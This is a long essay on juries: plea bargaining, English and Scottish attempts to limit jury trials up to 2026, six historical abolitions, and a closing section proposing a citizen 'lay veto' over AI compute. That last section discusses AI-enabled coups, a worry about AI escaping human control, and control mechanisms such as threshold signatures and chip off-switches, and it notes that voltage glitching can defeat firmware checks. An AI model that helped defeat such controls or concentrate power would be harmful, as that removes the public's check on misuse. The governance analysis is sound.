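Most American defendants never go before a trial jury. In recent years about 97 per cent of the people sentenced in federal courts have pleaded guilty, according to the US Sentencing Commission. The Pew Research Center counted 71,954 defendants in federal criminal cases in fiscal year 2022, of whom 2.3 per cent went to trial and 0.4 per cent were acquitted at trial. In 2012, the Supreme Court described American criminal justice as "for the most part a system of pleas, not a system of trials".

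In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence. Because the defendant consents, this does not breach the constitutional right to a jury. But the prosecutor has a large influence over the sentence a defendant risks by refusing. Suppose a defendant has a 60 per cent chance of being convicted at trial and would then get ten years. The expected sentence is six years, so a defendant who cares only about the average will accept any offer below that. If the prosecutor can add a charge that raises the sentence after trial to 20 years, the same defendant will accept 11 years, though the evidence has not changed. With a threat of 30 years, even someone with only a 20 per cent chance of conviction would do better on average by accepting five.

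The US Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to threaten defendants with heavier charges if they refuse to plead guilty. Paul Hayes was charged in Kentucky with forging a cheque for $88.30, and the prosecutor offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty. When Hayes refused, the prosecutor had him indicted again as a habitual offender, and he received a mandatory life sentence. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Ten years earlier it had struck down part of a federal kidnapping law because only defendants who chose a jury risked the death penalty. Prosecutors can therefore use plea negotiations to penalise defendants for asking for a jury in much the way that Congress may not do by law.

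Plea bargaining weakens the lay veto without removing it. The chance that a jury will acquit affects the deals prosecutors have to offer, so juries influence many cases they never hear. But juries can't do much for a defendant who is too afraid of a longer sentence to go to trial. A political defendant who expects a sympathetic jury, has good lawyers and wants publicity is much more likely to refuse a deal and go to trial, as Reid and Dunn did.

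### Defeats in the House of Lords, 2000 to 2007

The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, is part of the reason English juries have survived. No party has a majority there, and it can delay most bills for about a year. After that, the elected House of Commons can pass them without the Lords' consent under the Parliament Acts.

Most of the disputes have concerned "either-way" offences, such as theft and many assaults, which either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can try. The Criminal Bar Association explains in *The Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (2026) that magistrates currently first decide whether a case is too serious for their sentencing powers or unusually complex. If it is neither, they can try it, but the defendant may still choose a jury trial in the Crown Court.

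In 2000 the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, tried to end some defendants' right to choose a jury trial, an idea he had opposed when Labour was out of office. The Lords rejected his bill by 222 to 126, with eight Labour members voting against it, according to The Irish Times' *Defeat in Lords kills Straw bill*. A second version lost by 184 to 88. According to The Independent, about 18,000 defendants a year would have lost the choice.

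In 2003, Straw's successor, David Blunkett, tried to pass a bill that would let a judge try a case without a jury if the defendant asked for it, if the case was complex or lengthy, or if there was a danger of jury tampering. The Lords rejected these clauses by 210 to 136 (*Peers reject Blunkett's attempt to limit trial by jury*, The Independent), and retired judges were among the critics. In the compromise that followed, the government kept judge-only trials where there was a danger of tampering and gave up the defendant's option. It also kept a section on complex fraud, but promised that it would not take effect without another vote in both Houses.

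That vote never succeeded. In March 2007 the Lords voted by 216 to 143 to delay a separate bill for juryless fraud trials. New Law Journal's *Peers scupper non-jury plans* calls the bill the government's third attempt, and reports that the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, threatened to use the Parliament Act. The government gave up, and Parliament repealed the unused fraud section in 2012.

Ministers had relied heavily on the Jubilee Line case, a fraud trial over a London Underground extension. The trial cost £60 million and collapsed after 21 months, and ministers thought such trials were too demanding for jurors. The psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock interviewed the jurors afterwards and found that they had understood the evidence well. Her interviews weakened the government's main example, though they do not show that every jury would cope.

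### The Courts and Tribunals Bill

The next attempt was a response to a backlog of cases, not to intimidation or politically awkward verdicts. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in June 2026, about twice the level before the pandemic, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). Almost a third of them had been waiting for a year or more.

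In 2025 Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, reviewed the criminal courts for the government and recommended that a judge and two magistrates should try cases in which the likely sentence was three years or less. David Lammy, the Justice Secretary, went further and removed the magistrates. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), introduced on 25 February 2026, would have created a "Bench Division" of the Crown Court in which a judge sat alone for either-way cases under the three-year threshold. In 2020 Lammy had called juryless trials a bad idea.

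The House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 10 March by 304 votes to 203, according to Beyond the Vote's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). The government's lead of 101 was well below the majority of 174 Labour won in 2024. Thousands of lawyers, including retired judges, signed an open letter asking the prime minister to drop the plan. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, argued that restricting juries would use resources without reducing the backlog. It also warned of legal challenges to the bill's retrospective provisions, which raised the same problem as in the Nalchik case, where the defendants lost their jury after they were arrested.

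Much of the debate was about how much time judge-alone trials would save. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, told a Commons committee that the saving "will be enormous", and that Ontario's Attorney General also gave evidence in favour of such trials. Ontario is an imperfect guide, because defendants in Canada usually choose whether to have a jury, and those who choose a judge may have shorter cases. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated that the Bench Division would save only around 2 per cent of Crown Court time. The Commons Justice Committee concluded that the government should have published firmer evidence alongside the bill.

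The government dropped the Bench Division on 4 October 2026. By then Alex Norris had replaced Lammy, which probably made it easier to retreat. In the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), Norris cited "the strength of feeling" about the proposal. The government's reply to the committee, quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*, also cited the committee's evidence and representations from members of both Houses.

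The House of Lords had not yet voted on the bill, but ministers had good reason to expect opposition there. By convention, the Lords do not block a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto. ObiterJ (2026), a legal blog, had pointed out in February that the plan was not in Labour's 2024 manifesto, so the convention would not apply.

### What stayed in the bill

The reversal received most of the attention, but several other restrictions on juries remained.

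- **The defendant's choice.** Courts would have the final say on where an either-way case is heard. This is the change that the Lords had rejected twice in 2000.
- **Longer magistrates' sentences.** Ministers could raise the maximum that magistrates can impose from 12 months to 18 or 24.
- **Fraud.** A judge alone could try technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases, which the Lords had stopped in 2007.
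- **The list of offences.** Schedule 3ZA of the bill lists the offences that can lead to a juryless fraud trial, and ministers could change the list by regulation.

The first two would work together. At present, magistrates must send a burglary case likely to bring a 15-month sentence to the Crown Court, where a jury would try it. If ministers raised the limit to 18 months, magistrates could keep the case and the defendant could not object. Someone facing six months, who can now choose a jury, would also lose that choice. Dropping the Bench Division mostly restored juries for people likely to get between the new magistrates' limit and three years, but anyone likely to get less than that limit could still lose a jury trial.

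This change of forum would not remove lay people, since most magistrates are volunteers without law degrees, who usually sit in threes. But magistrates apply for the job, receive training and serve for years, so they lack the independence that jurors get from being randomly selected and serving for only one case. The bill would also replace the automatic right to a new hearing in the Crown Court with an appeal that needs permission.

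The Justice Committee was "not convinced" that magistrates' courts could handle the extra cases. There were about 15,000 magistrates in 2025, and the committee thought the target of 21,000 by 2029 was unrealistic. The government replied that it was on track, with 655 appointments between April and June 2026, up from 384 in the same months of 2025. At that rate it would appoint about 2,600 a year, which could meet the target only if few existing magistrates resigned or retired.

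Ministers argue that some defendants choose a jury to play for time. They are probably partly right, because a long queue gives guilty defendants reason to hope that witnesses will lose interest. But there are other reasons to want a jury. In 2022, 26 per cent of black defendants chose the Crown Court, against 15 per cent of white defendants, according to the committee's figures in Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have 'far-reaching' effect on race relations*. Lammy's own 2017 review of the justice system had found that juries convicted people of different ethnic backgrounds at very similar rates. The government has promised an independently led review of the effect on ethnic minorities.

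The power to change the list of offences may matter most in the long run, because a government could use it to lengthen the list without a new Act. Russia's government had to go back to parliament each time it wanted to exclude more crimes. The requirement that a case be technical and lengthy would still limit how far ministers could go. At committee stage Kieran Mullan, a Conservative justice spokesman, objected that a single listed offence would be enough to take a whole case away from a jury, even if the other charges were not listed. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026) gives the text of his amendment, which would have required every charge to be listed.

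In October, the campaign group JUSTICE wrote to the Lords committee that examines ministerial powers about the Courts and Tribunals Bill. The bill finished its Commons stages on 13 October, and the Lords debated it in detail on 10 and 16 November and again at report stage on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). By 2 December it had not had its Lords third reading, so it was not yet law. If the Lords amend a bill, the Commons must consider the changes, and ministers can ask MPs to reverse them.

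### Scotland's two retreats

Scotland has its own courts and a parliament that can legislate on criminal trials. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the Scottish government introduced an emergency bill that included a power to hold serious trials without a jury. Scottish juries have 15 members, who could hardly sit safely together in a jury box, and ministers feared a large backlog. Lawyers and opposition parties objected, and the government withdrew the jury proposal the day after introducing the bill.

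The courts then found a way to keep juries. From September 2020, jurors sat well apart in cinemas and watched their trials by video link. This cost money and came too late to prevent a backlog, but it dealt with the problem ministers had given as their reason for removing juries. If the emergency Act had included the power to remove them, there would have been much less pressure to look for alternatives.

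The second proposal, a pilot in which judges would try rape cases alone, had a more serious argument behind it. In 2020–21 about 51 per cent of rape and attempted rape prosecutions in Scotland ended in conviction, compared with 91 per cent for all crimes. Studies with mock juries had also found that some people believe myths about rape, for example that a victim would always fight back or report the crime at once. The government included the pilot in a bill it introduced in April 2023.

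Critics questioned both parts of the argument. Rape cases often depend on one person's word against another's, so a lower conviction rate would be likely even with perfectly fair jurors. And when Cheryl Thomas, a legal academic in London, surveyed people who had just served on real juries in England and Wales, very few believed the myths. Researchers can learn more from hearing mock jurors discuss a case than from a questionnaire, but mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, so the two kinds of study are hard to compare. A pilot might have helped to settle the question, but its defendants would have faced long sentences without the jury that everyone else accused of a serious crime could expect.

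Defence lawyers' associations across Scotland said their members would refuse to take part in the pilot of juryless trials because they wanted to keep the jury. A lack of lawyers had also stopped a trial in Turin in 1976, but there the Red Brigades had frightened them away. The governing Scottish National Party had no majority, and in October 2024 the Justice Secretary, Angela Constance, dropped the pilot because it lacked support in parliament.

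The rest of the bill passed in September 2025. It abolished "not proven", a second form of acquittal unique to Scotland, and raised the votes needed to convict from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10, so blocking a conviction now takes six jurors rather than eight.

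## What separates jury systems that lasted from those that were abolished?

Ministers in England and Scotland backed down from limiting jury trials because legislators and lawyers opposed them. Six other governments ended the independent jury between 1941 and 1995, and most met little resistance. Threats to jurors, the main reason given for trials without juries in Northern Ireland, had little to do with any of the six abolitions.

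### Six abolitions

France introduced juries in 1791 as an expression of popular sovereignty. The historian James Donovan describes a long struggle between governments and jurors, who often acquitted defendants in both ordinary and political cases because they thought the punishments in Napoleon's penal code too harsh. Governments tried to influence who sat on juries, lowered some penalties and moved many crimes to courts without juries. In 1932 jurors gained a say in the sentence, so they had less need to acquit defendants just to spare them a harsh punishment. The Vichy regime, which governed France under German domination, ended the jury's independence with a law of 25 November 1941 that made six jurors decide guilt together with three judges. If the judges agreed, they needed only two jurors for a majority.

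Vichy did not need its law merging juries with judges to convict its enemies, because three months earlier it had created the Special Sections, courts of professional judges for communists and anarchists. The merger outlived the regime, and the French assize court has been a mixed panel ever since (Germain 2018, *Trials by Peers*). Democratic Germany had already made a similar change in January 1924, when its justice minister, Erich Emminger, merged juries with judges by emergency decree, largely to save money.

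Japan had juries from 1928 to 1943. They heard fewer than 500 cases, and hardly any towards the end. The Jury Act gave defendants good reasons to avoid a jury, though writers have often put the low numbers down to Japanese trust in professional judges. Anyone who chose a jury gave up the right to appeal on the facts, and a judge who disliked the jurors' answers could call a new jury. The government suspended the Act in April 1943 because of the war and promised to bring it back afterwards, but never did. Since 2009 citizens have sat with judges in a mixed court instead.

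According to a popular story, the Indian government abolished juries because of one verdict. In April 1959 Kawas Nanavati, a naval commander, shot dead Prem Ahuja, who was having an affair with Nanavati's wife. Part of the Bombay press took Nanavati's side, and the jury acquitted him eight to one. The judge thought the verdict perverse and used his power under Indian law to refer the case to the High Court, which convicted Nanavati in 1960.

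India was already moving away from juries before Nanavati's trial. The Law Commission had recommended abolition in 1958, before the shooting, and some state governments, which decided where to use juries, had already cut them back. The historian James Jaffe has shown that juries went on sitting in parts of the country after the trial, and the criminal procedure code of 1973 finally left them out. The verdict probably made juries harder to defend, but Indians had older grounds for distrusting them. Under British rule, Europeans accused of crimes against Indians could claim a jury that was at least half European, and such juries were notorious for acquitting them.

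Singapore limited juries to capital cases in 1960 and abolished them in 1969. As a defence lawyer, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew had won murder acquittals for four men accused of killing a British airman in a riot. He later wrote that he had worked on the jurors' prejudices and felt sick at the result. The government argued that jurors shrank from convicting when the penalty was death. David Marshall, a former chief minister and the city's best-known defence lawyer, fought the bill and lost. Two judges took over capital trials, and since 1992 a single judge has heard them.

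South Africa abolished juries in the same year. The law had long let defendants choose a judge instead, and very few still wanted a jury. By then only white people served as jurors, and white juries had a record of leniency towards white defendants accused of killing black people, so even opponents of apartheid had little reason to miss them. Juries had not restrained the government either. Three judges heard the treason case against Nelson Mandela and others without a jury, and in March 1961 they acquitted everyone still on trial.

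Malaysia ended jury trial in 1995. The usual arguments were that judges would try cases more quickly and cheaply and that clever lawyers could sway laypeople. By then juries sat only in capital cases, and emergency regulations of 1975 had already removed them from security trials. When the Privy Council in London, then Malaysia's final court of appeal, held those regulations invalid in 1978, parliament re-enacted them within weeks and backdated the new law. One of the last juries sided with the prosecution, convicting Mona Fandey, a former pop singer, of murdering a politician.

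### How political were the motives?

Complaints about acquittals mattered most in France and Singapore, but they don't seem to have been mainly about juries freeing the government's opponents. Japan and South Africa abandoned juries that defendants rarely used. In Malaysia, the usual arguments against juries were cost and delay. Distrust of juries as a colonial import is most convincing as an explanation for abolition in India, though it probably also explains why Singaporeans and Malaysians did not protest much.

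These governments had less reason to worry about juries in political cases, because each already had another way to deal with its opponents. Vichy had the Special Sections. India had allowed detention without trial since 1950, and Singapore and Malaysia each allowed it under an Internal Security Act. South Africa could use special courts of judges. Japan's Jury Act had excluded political offences from the beginning, including breaches of the Peace Preservation Law, which the police used against communists. The six abolitions therefore show how easily a jury system can be abolished once it no longer matters to anyone powerful, but they reveal little about how a government reacts to a jury that seriously obstructs it. Russia and Hong Kong provide better evidence on that question.

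### The cases compared

The table lists these six with the earlier cases and adds Belgium, where parliament tried in 2016 to let courts without juries hear almost any crime. The dates are for the main attempts to remove juries.

| Place | Legal status | Who decides on exclusion | Reason given | Other court ready? | Who defended the jury | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1973 | Ordinary law | Parliament; prosecutor since 2007 | Intimidation, biased jurors | Ordinary courts, minus the jury | A few MPs, some lawyers | Juryless trials continue |
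| Republic of Ireland, 1972 | Constitution, with an exception | Government and prosecutor | Intimidation | Yes, under a 1939 Act | Civil liberties groups | Juryless court still sits |
| Russia, 2008 | Constitution, capital cases only | Parliament; prosecutor through the charge | Fear, family ties, acquittals | Yes, panels of judges | Public Chamber, two dissenting judges | Jury kept but narrowed |
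| Hong Kong, 2020 | Basic Law | Secretary for Justice | Juror safety, secrets, foreign factors | Partly; new panels for the gravest cases | Defence lawyers | No juries in major security trials |
| England, 2000–2026 | Ordinary law | Parliament; judge if there is tampering | Cost, backlog, tampering | Yes, magistrates | House of Lords, lawyers, MPs | Jury kept; some cuts still in a bill |
| Scotland, 2020–2024 | Ordinary law | Parliament | Pandemic, rape convictions | Partly, for lesser crimes | Defence lawyers, opposition parties | Both plans dropped |
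| United States, since 1861 | Constitution | Nobody, for civilians charged with serious crimes | War, terrorism | Military commissions | Supreme Court, usually after the war | Jury kept; few trials |
| Italy, 1977 | Mixed court, under ordinary law | Parliament | Intimidation | Yes, professional judges | Communist Party, trade unions | Lay judges kept |
| Belgium, 2016 | Constitution | Parliament and prosecutors | Cost, delay | Yes, juryless courts | Constitutional Court | Law struck down in 2017 |
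| France, 1941 | Ordinary law | Vichy government | Too many acquittals | Yes, for political cases | Nobody able to object | Merged with judges |
| Japan, 1943 | Ordinary law | Parliament | War | Yes, judges | No strong campaign | Suspended for good |
| India, 1950s to 1973 | Ordinary law | State governments, then parliament | Jurors thought unsuitable | Yes, judges | No strong campaign | Abolished |
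| Singapore, 1969 | Ordinary law | Parliament | Reluctance to convict | Yes, judges | David Marshall, other lawyers | Abolished |
| South Africa, 1969 | Ordinary law | Parliament | Little used | Yes, judge with or without assessors | No strong campaign | Abolished |
| Malaysia, 1995 | Ordinary law | Parliament | Cost, delay, emotion | Yes, judges | No strong campaign | Abolished |

Fifteen places are too few for statistics, and they are not a representative sample. The sample includes only places where somebody tried to remove or bypass the jury, so it omits countries where juries have continued undisturbed for a century. The cases are also not independent, because many of the fifteen inherited juries from English law and governments copy each other. Hong Kong's first certificate, for example, copied Northern Ireland's wording. The reasons given here are the ones officials stated, and officials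 may have had others they never disclosed. A Russian committee chairman revealed one such reason when he mentioned a pending case.

### Entrenchment

Excluding Italy, which has a mixed court, five of the places in the table protected juries in a constitution and nine did not. None of the five abolished the jury outright, while six of the nine did. Constitutional protection was weaker than this suggests, though, because in Ireland, Russia and Hong Kong the state still removed juries from the trials it cared about most and kept them for ordinary murders.

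Each of those three texts has a gap: Ireland's allows special courts, Russia's covers only capital cases, and Hong Kong's can be overridden by Beijing. Australia's constitution has a less obvious one. It requires a jury for any federal crime tried on indictment, but the High Court has long let parliament decide which crimes those are.

Belgium's constitutional text is stronger, but prosecutors had long used findings of mitigating circumstances to send most of the cases it covers to courts without juries. A 2016 law extended this practice to nearly all of them, and the Constitutional Court struck down the extension in December 2017. Belgian juries still hear few cases, but parliament could not abolish them by ordinary law.

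A constitutional guarantee has been neither necessary nor sufficient for juries to last. Spain is the clearest case of a guarantee failing. Its 1931 constitution said that the people would take part in justice through the jury, but Franco's side suspended jury trial in September 1936, two months into the civil war, and did not feel bound by a constitution it was fighting to overthrow. England's juries have lasted for centuries even though Parliament could abolish them by ordinary statute.

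Constitutional entrenchment seems to protect juries from a government that accepts the constitution and cannot easily amend it or find a favorable interpretation of it.

 

### Organised defenders

Organised defenders helped keep juries in England and lay judges in Turin, and protest worked even under colonial rule. In October 1892 the British government of Bengal withdrew juries from murder trials and some other cases. Educated Bengalis campaigned against the decision in the press and at public meetings, a commission reviewed it, and the government restored the juries in 1893. Nobody mounted a comparable campaign when India's states abolished juries after independence.

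The novelist Fyodor Dostoyevsky thought Russian jurors acquitted too readily because the emperor had given the people juries as a gift, and they did not feel responsible for a right they had not fought for. Gurinskaya, who retells the argument, also cites Nikolai Kovalev's finding that most countries with deeply rooted juries kept them in the face of terrorism. The idea that people defend what they once fought for fits the United States well but France badly, since the French jury came out of a revolution and still lost its independence.

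Having a strong defender was not enough to save the jury in Singapore. Marshall was famous, eloquent and an expert on the subject, but Lee's party had won every seat in parliament in 1968, so the only members he could try to persuade belonged to the party that had proposed the bill. In France in 1941, parliament was not meeting. In England, by contrast, the jury's defenders had a second chamber that ministers did not control, and in Scotland they faced a government without a majority.

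This suggests that whether the government needs the consent of someone it does not control is a better predictor than whether a campaign exists. Northern Ireland fits this pattern poorly. The Lords could have delayed the 1973 Act, and MPs of any party could have voted against it, but most of them agreed with ministers that the emergency justified it. The power to refuse does little to protect juries when the people who hold it are afraid of the defendants.

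### How easy it is to change forum

Almost every government in the table that got rid of juries already had another court that could take the cases. But England has kept juries alongside its magistrates' courts, and Hong Kong had no juryless court that could impose a life sentence until Beijing created one.

An alternative court can even help juries survive, by removing the government's reason to attack them. The sociologist José Toharia argued that judges in the ordinary courts of Franco's Spain were fairly independent because the regime sent political cases to special tribunals and had little need to interfere with the rest. Brazil's military government, in power from 1964 to 1985, kept juries for murder and tried its political opponents in military courts.

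Tamir Moustafa and Tom Ginsburg, who edited a book on courts in authoritarian states, list four ways in which such governments contain judges. These governments make a judge's career depend on restraint, split the court system so that sensitive cases go elsewhere, limit who can bring a case, and weaken the lawyers and groups that support the courts. Career pressure hardly works on jurors, who have no judicial career to lose. Sending sensitive cases elsewhere is therefore more important for a government that has juries, and Russia, Hong Kong and Vichy all did this.

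As the war turned against it, Vichy went further with the courts martial of January 1944, which had summary procedures and anonymous judges, according to Bancaud, a historian of the French judiciary. Ordinary courts and special courts staffed by professional judges still operated alongside them.

Governments can take cases away from juries for reasons that aren't political. Since 2023, panels of five professional judges have tried most rape cases in France at first instance, partly to get cases to trial sooner. Jacobin's *The Pelicot Trial Exposes France's Jury Problem* (2025) criticizes this change for keeping ordinary citizens out of the country's largest modern rape trial, in which the judges convicted Gisèle Pelicot's husband and 50 other men. When one of the men appealed, a court of professional judges and nine jurors raised his sentence from nine years to ten. Defenders of the French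 jury are now trying to save this kind of mixed court, which the Vichy regime created.

### How often juries blocked the state

Acquittal rates alone do not explain which jury systems lasted. England kept its juries, though they acquitted a much larger share of defendants in 1983 than Russian juries did in 2013, when Russia's parliament reduced the range of cases juries could hear. Beijing provided for trials without a jury under Hong Kong's National Security Law before any jury had heard a charge under that law.

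France is the best evidence for this explanation, because Donovan traces French juries' loss of cases, and finally of their independence, to acquittal rates that stayed high for more than a century. That response was very slow, but governments react much faster when they expect a jury to refuse to convict in a case they care about. The Diplock Commission acted on such an expectation, and Russia changed its law while the Nalchik defendants were waiting for trial.

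Few people defend a jury system that is almost never used. Japan and South Africa gave up their juries with little protest, partly because few people had ever had a jury trial or knew anyone who had. English juries try thousands of ordinary burglaries and assaults, which may help protect the system by giving many citizens some experience of it and barristers a reason to fight for it. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many of the people who defended juries in 2026 talked about everyday crime.

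### New juries without the political cases

Some governments have added juries, usually with a list of exceptions. Spain restored jury trial in 1995 but excluded cases tried by the Audiencia Nacional, the national court that handles terrorism. It still ran into political trouble in 1997, when a jury in San Sebastián acquitted Mikel Otegi, a young Basque nationalist, of murdering two policemen. A higher court ordered a retrial because the jurors had not explained their verdict well enough. Kazakhstan, which began using jurors in 2007, excludes them from state security and terrorism cases, and its jurors decide together with a judge.

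Uzbekistan is the newest example. President Shavkat Mirziyoyev announced a "jury of public representatives" in a speech on 26 December 2025 and praised the results in common law countries, according to Qalampir.uz's *The institution of a "jury of public representatives" will be introduced*. Asia-Plus' *Uzbekistan launches jury trial system as an experiment* reports that a February 2026 decree scheduled the system to start in November in Tashkent, the capital, and the surrounding region. Juries would hear particularly serious crimes, except those against peace and security.

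That exception is narrower than a ban on political cases. In Uzbekistan's criminal code, the chapter on crimes against peace and security covers terrorism, genocide and waging war, while treason and attempts to overthrow the constitutional order are in the next chapter. If the decree means only the first chapter, a treason case could in principle go before a jury, though the detailed rules may well close that gap. gov.uz's *An Analysis of the 2026 Reforms* says the jury system will ensure public acceptance of judicial decisions, which is close to what lay members did for Soviet courts.

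In August Mirziyoyev approved a strategy for the courts up to 2030. It would raise the number of crime categories that juries hear to at least three, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Measures discussed to further advance reforms in the judicial and legal system* (2026). As of early December there was no public report that the pilot had begun, though a first trial could have started unnoticed. Other parts of the programme were running late. The government was due to draft a rule by June letting defence lawyers submit a written opinion alongside the indictment, but the Senate was still discussing it on 28 November, according to UZA's *Senat Raisi* (2026).

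## How would a lay veto over AI compute work?

A lay veto over AI compute would let citizens stop a company or government from using a large number of chips for a particular purpose, much as a jury can refuse to convict a particular defendant. Nobody has built one, but engineers have designed parts of the mechanism, mostly assuming that governments would hold the veto. Separately, political theorists and campaigners have argued that randomly chosen citizens should have a say over AI.

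### Why spread control at all?

One reason for a lay veto comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company might be able to seize power with hardly anyone's help.

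Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want decisions about powerful AI spread over more people. They recommend that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, disclose how they use their compute, and secure their systems even against their own senior executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid a single centralised AI project if they can.

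These recommendations would share control mostly among people in companies, government and outside auditing bodies. The argument for including ordinary citizens is that they can be drawn by lot, so nobody appoints them. If the danger is a president or a chief executive, that person's appointees are a poor check, and critics have the same worry about Hong Kong's designated judges.

Others want shared control for different reasons. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control. In *d/acc* (2025), he wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if there are signs of catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is about rivalry between states. A country that is strong now but falling behind in AI might be tempted to use its army while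 it still can, and a guaranteed say over how others use AI could make it feel safer.

The coup argument is weaker for keyholders, the people whose approval is technically required before a protected use of compute can start. A soldier can refuse at the moment of the act, knowing what the order is, whereas a keyholder might approve a training run months before anyone knows what the model will be used for. A dozen keyholders are also few compared with an army.

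### Which acts would need approval?

A very large training run is the easiest act to define, because regulators already measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and gives its developer extra duties. But keyholders would know least at this stage, since the model wouldn't exist yet.

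A large deployment, in which many copies of a finished model run at once, is closer to the soldier's situation. Anyone who wanted to replace thousands of officials with AI would need a great deal of compute to run it, and keyholders could ask what the copies were for. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes allowing vetoes over deployment and the transfer of technology, but not over research. A veto would need specific grounds and credible, documented evidence, for example of use in mass surveillance of political opponents. By that standard, a veto over training would probably go too far, because much training is research.

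The third candidate is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model without the developer's help, so a release can't be taken back. A check on computing power would not catch a release, because copying a file takes almost none. Keyholders could control a release only if the developer encrypted the weights and needed the keyholders' approval to decrypt them.

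This is manageable only if the list of protected acts is short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, so a panel reviewing only their biggest runs and deployments might face dozens of requests a year. If it had to approve every job in a data centre, it would soon stop reading the requests.

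### How threshold authorisation works

Threshold authorisation is a rule under which at least k of n keyholders must approve. It relies on digital signatures. Each keyholder has a private key, which is secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. A signature made with the private key can be checked with the public one, but nobody can forge it from the public key. A protected training run could go like this:

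1. The developer writes a request that states the purpose, the chips and the maximum number of operations. Software turns it into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a word.
2. The keyholders examine the request and the evidence for it. Each one who agrees signs the fingerprint.
3. A checking device holds all n public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. It counts the valid signatures from different keyholders.
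4. If there are at least k, the run can start. With fewer, nothing happens, so n−k+1 refusals block it.
5. The approval runs out after the stated number of operations, and a longer run needs a new request.

The internet already depends on a small version of this. ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, keeps the master signing key for the domain-name system at two guarded sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from the technical community, and staff can use the key only if at least three take part. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, some volunteers sent their keys to ICANN's staff and followed the key-signing ceremony remotely. ICANN chose the volunteers for their standing in the field, and what they approve is routine, so the example shows that the procedure works but not how it would cope with a real dispute.

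The effect of a lay veto depends heavily on whether silence counts as consent or refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed American framework that would require a government evaluation before a model's release. The evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Silence would count as consent, which rewards a developer who slows the evaluation. If a run needs signatures, silence counts as refusal, so delay helps whoever wants to stop the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory and how to choose signatories among the unsettled questions.

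Keyholders could also vote on rules instead of individual acts. In the scheme for rival states, chips would apply a set of rules automatically and accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participating states signed the change. A refusal would leave the old rules in force, so anything already allowed could continue. That is much less disruptive, but it makes the panel more like a legislature than a jury, because it could not refuse a particular use that the rules permit.

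### Where the check could sit

The simplest place to put a lay veto is in the operator's own software. A company could program the system that assigns jobs to chips to reject large jobs without enough signatures. Companies already use small thresholds like this internally. Anthropic, for example, said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights. Cloud providers also suspend customers and limit what they can use, and Ansari rates this kind of control as deployable today. But the operator's staff can change the software. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created in 2020 to review its decisions about posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

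Firmware, the low-level code inside a device, is harder to change because many devices run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a firmware update might make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. An attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

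The layout of a data centre could also support a lay veto. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them, which would make a large training run across groups impractical. Without seeing any code, inspectors could use cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had added faster cables. If the operator needed the keyholders' consent to install those cables, citizens would have a veto that anyone could check by walking through the building. The veto would also restrict harmless large jobs that need fast connections.

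The most ambitious place to put the veto is in the chip. Under the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), each chip would contain thousands of tiny security circuits, each doing a simple but necessary part of the chip's work. A circuit produces a random number, the authoriser signs it, and the signed reply lets the circuit keep working for a while. Without a fresh reply the circuit stops, and the chip's calculations come out wrong. The circuits need regular permission because an order to stop could not reliably reach a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

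| Place | What would stop an unapproved run | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's software | The system that assigns jobs rejects it | Access controls exist, run by the operator |
| Firmware | The chip stops without authorisation | Proposed; signed firmware already exists |
| Data centre | Slow links between groups of chips | Inspection is feasible; no such scheme in use |
| Chip | Security circuits withhold permission | Designs only |

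Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness and put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest, "speculative", because it has no prototype. Chips that meter their own use are one grade higher. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years for controls built into the hardware. A manufacturer that had started work then would have finished replacing the older chips at the frontier between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

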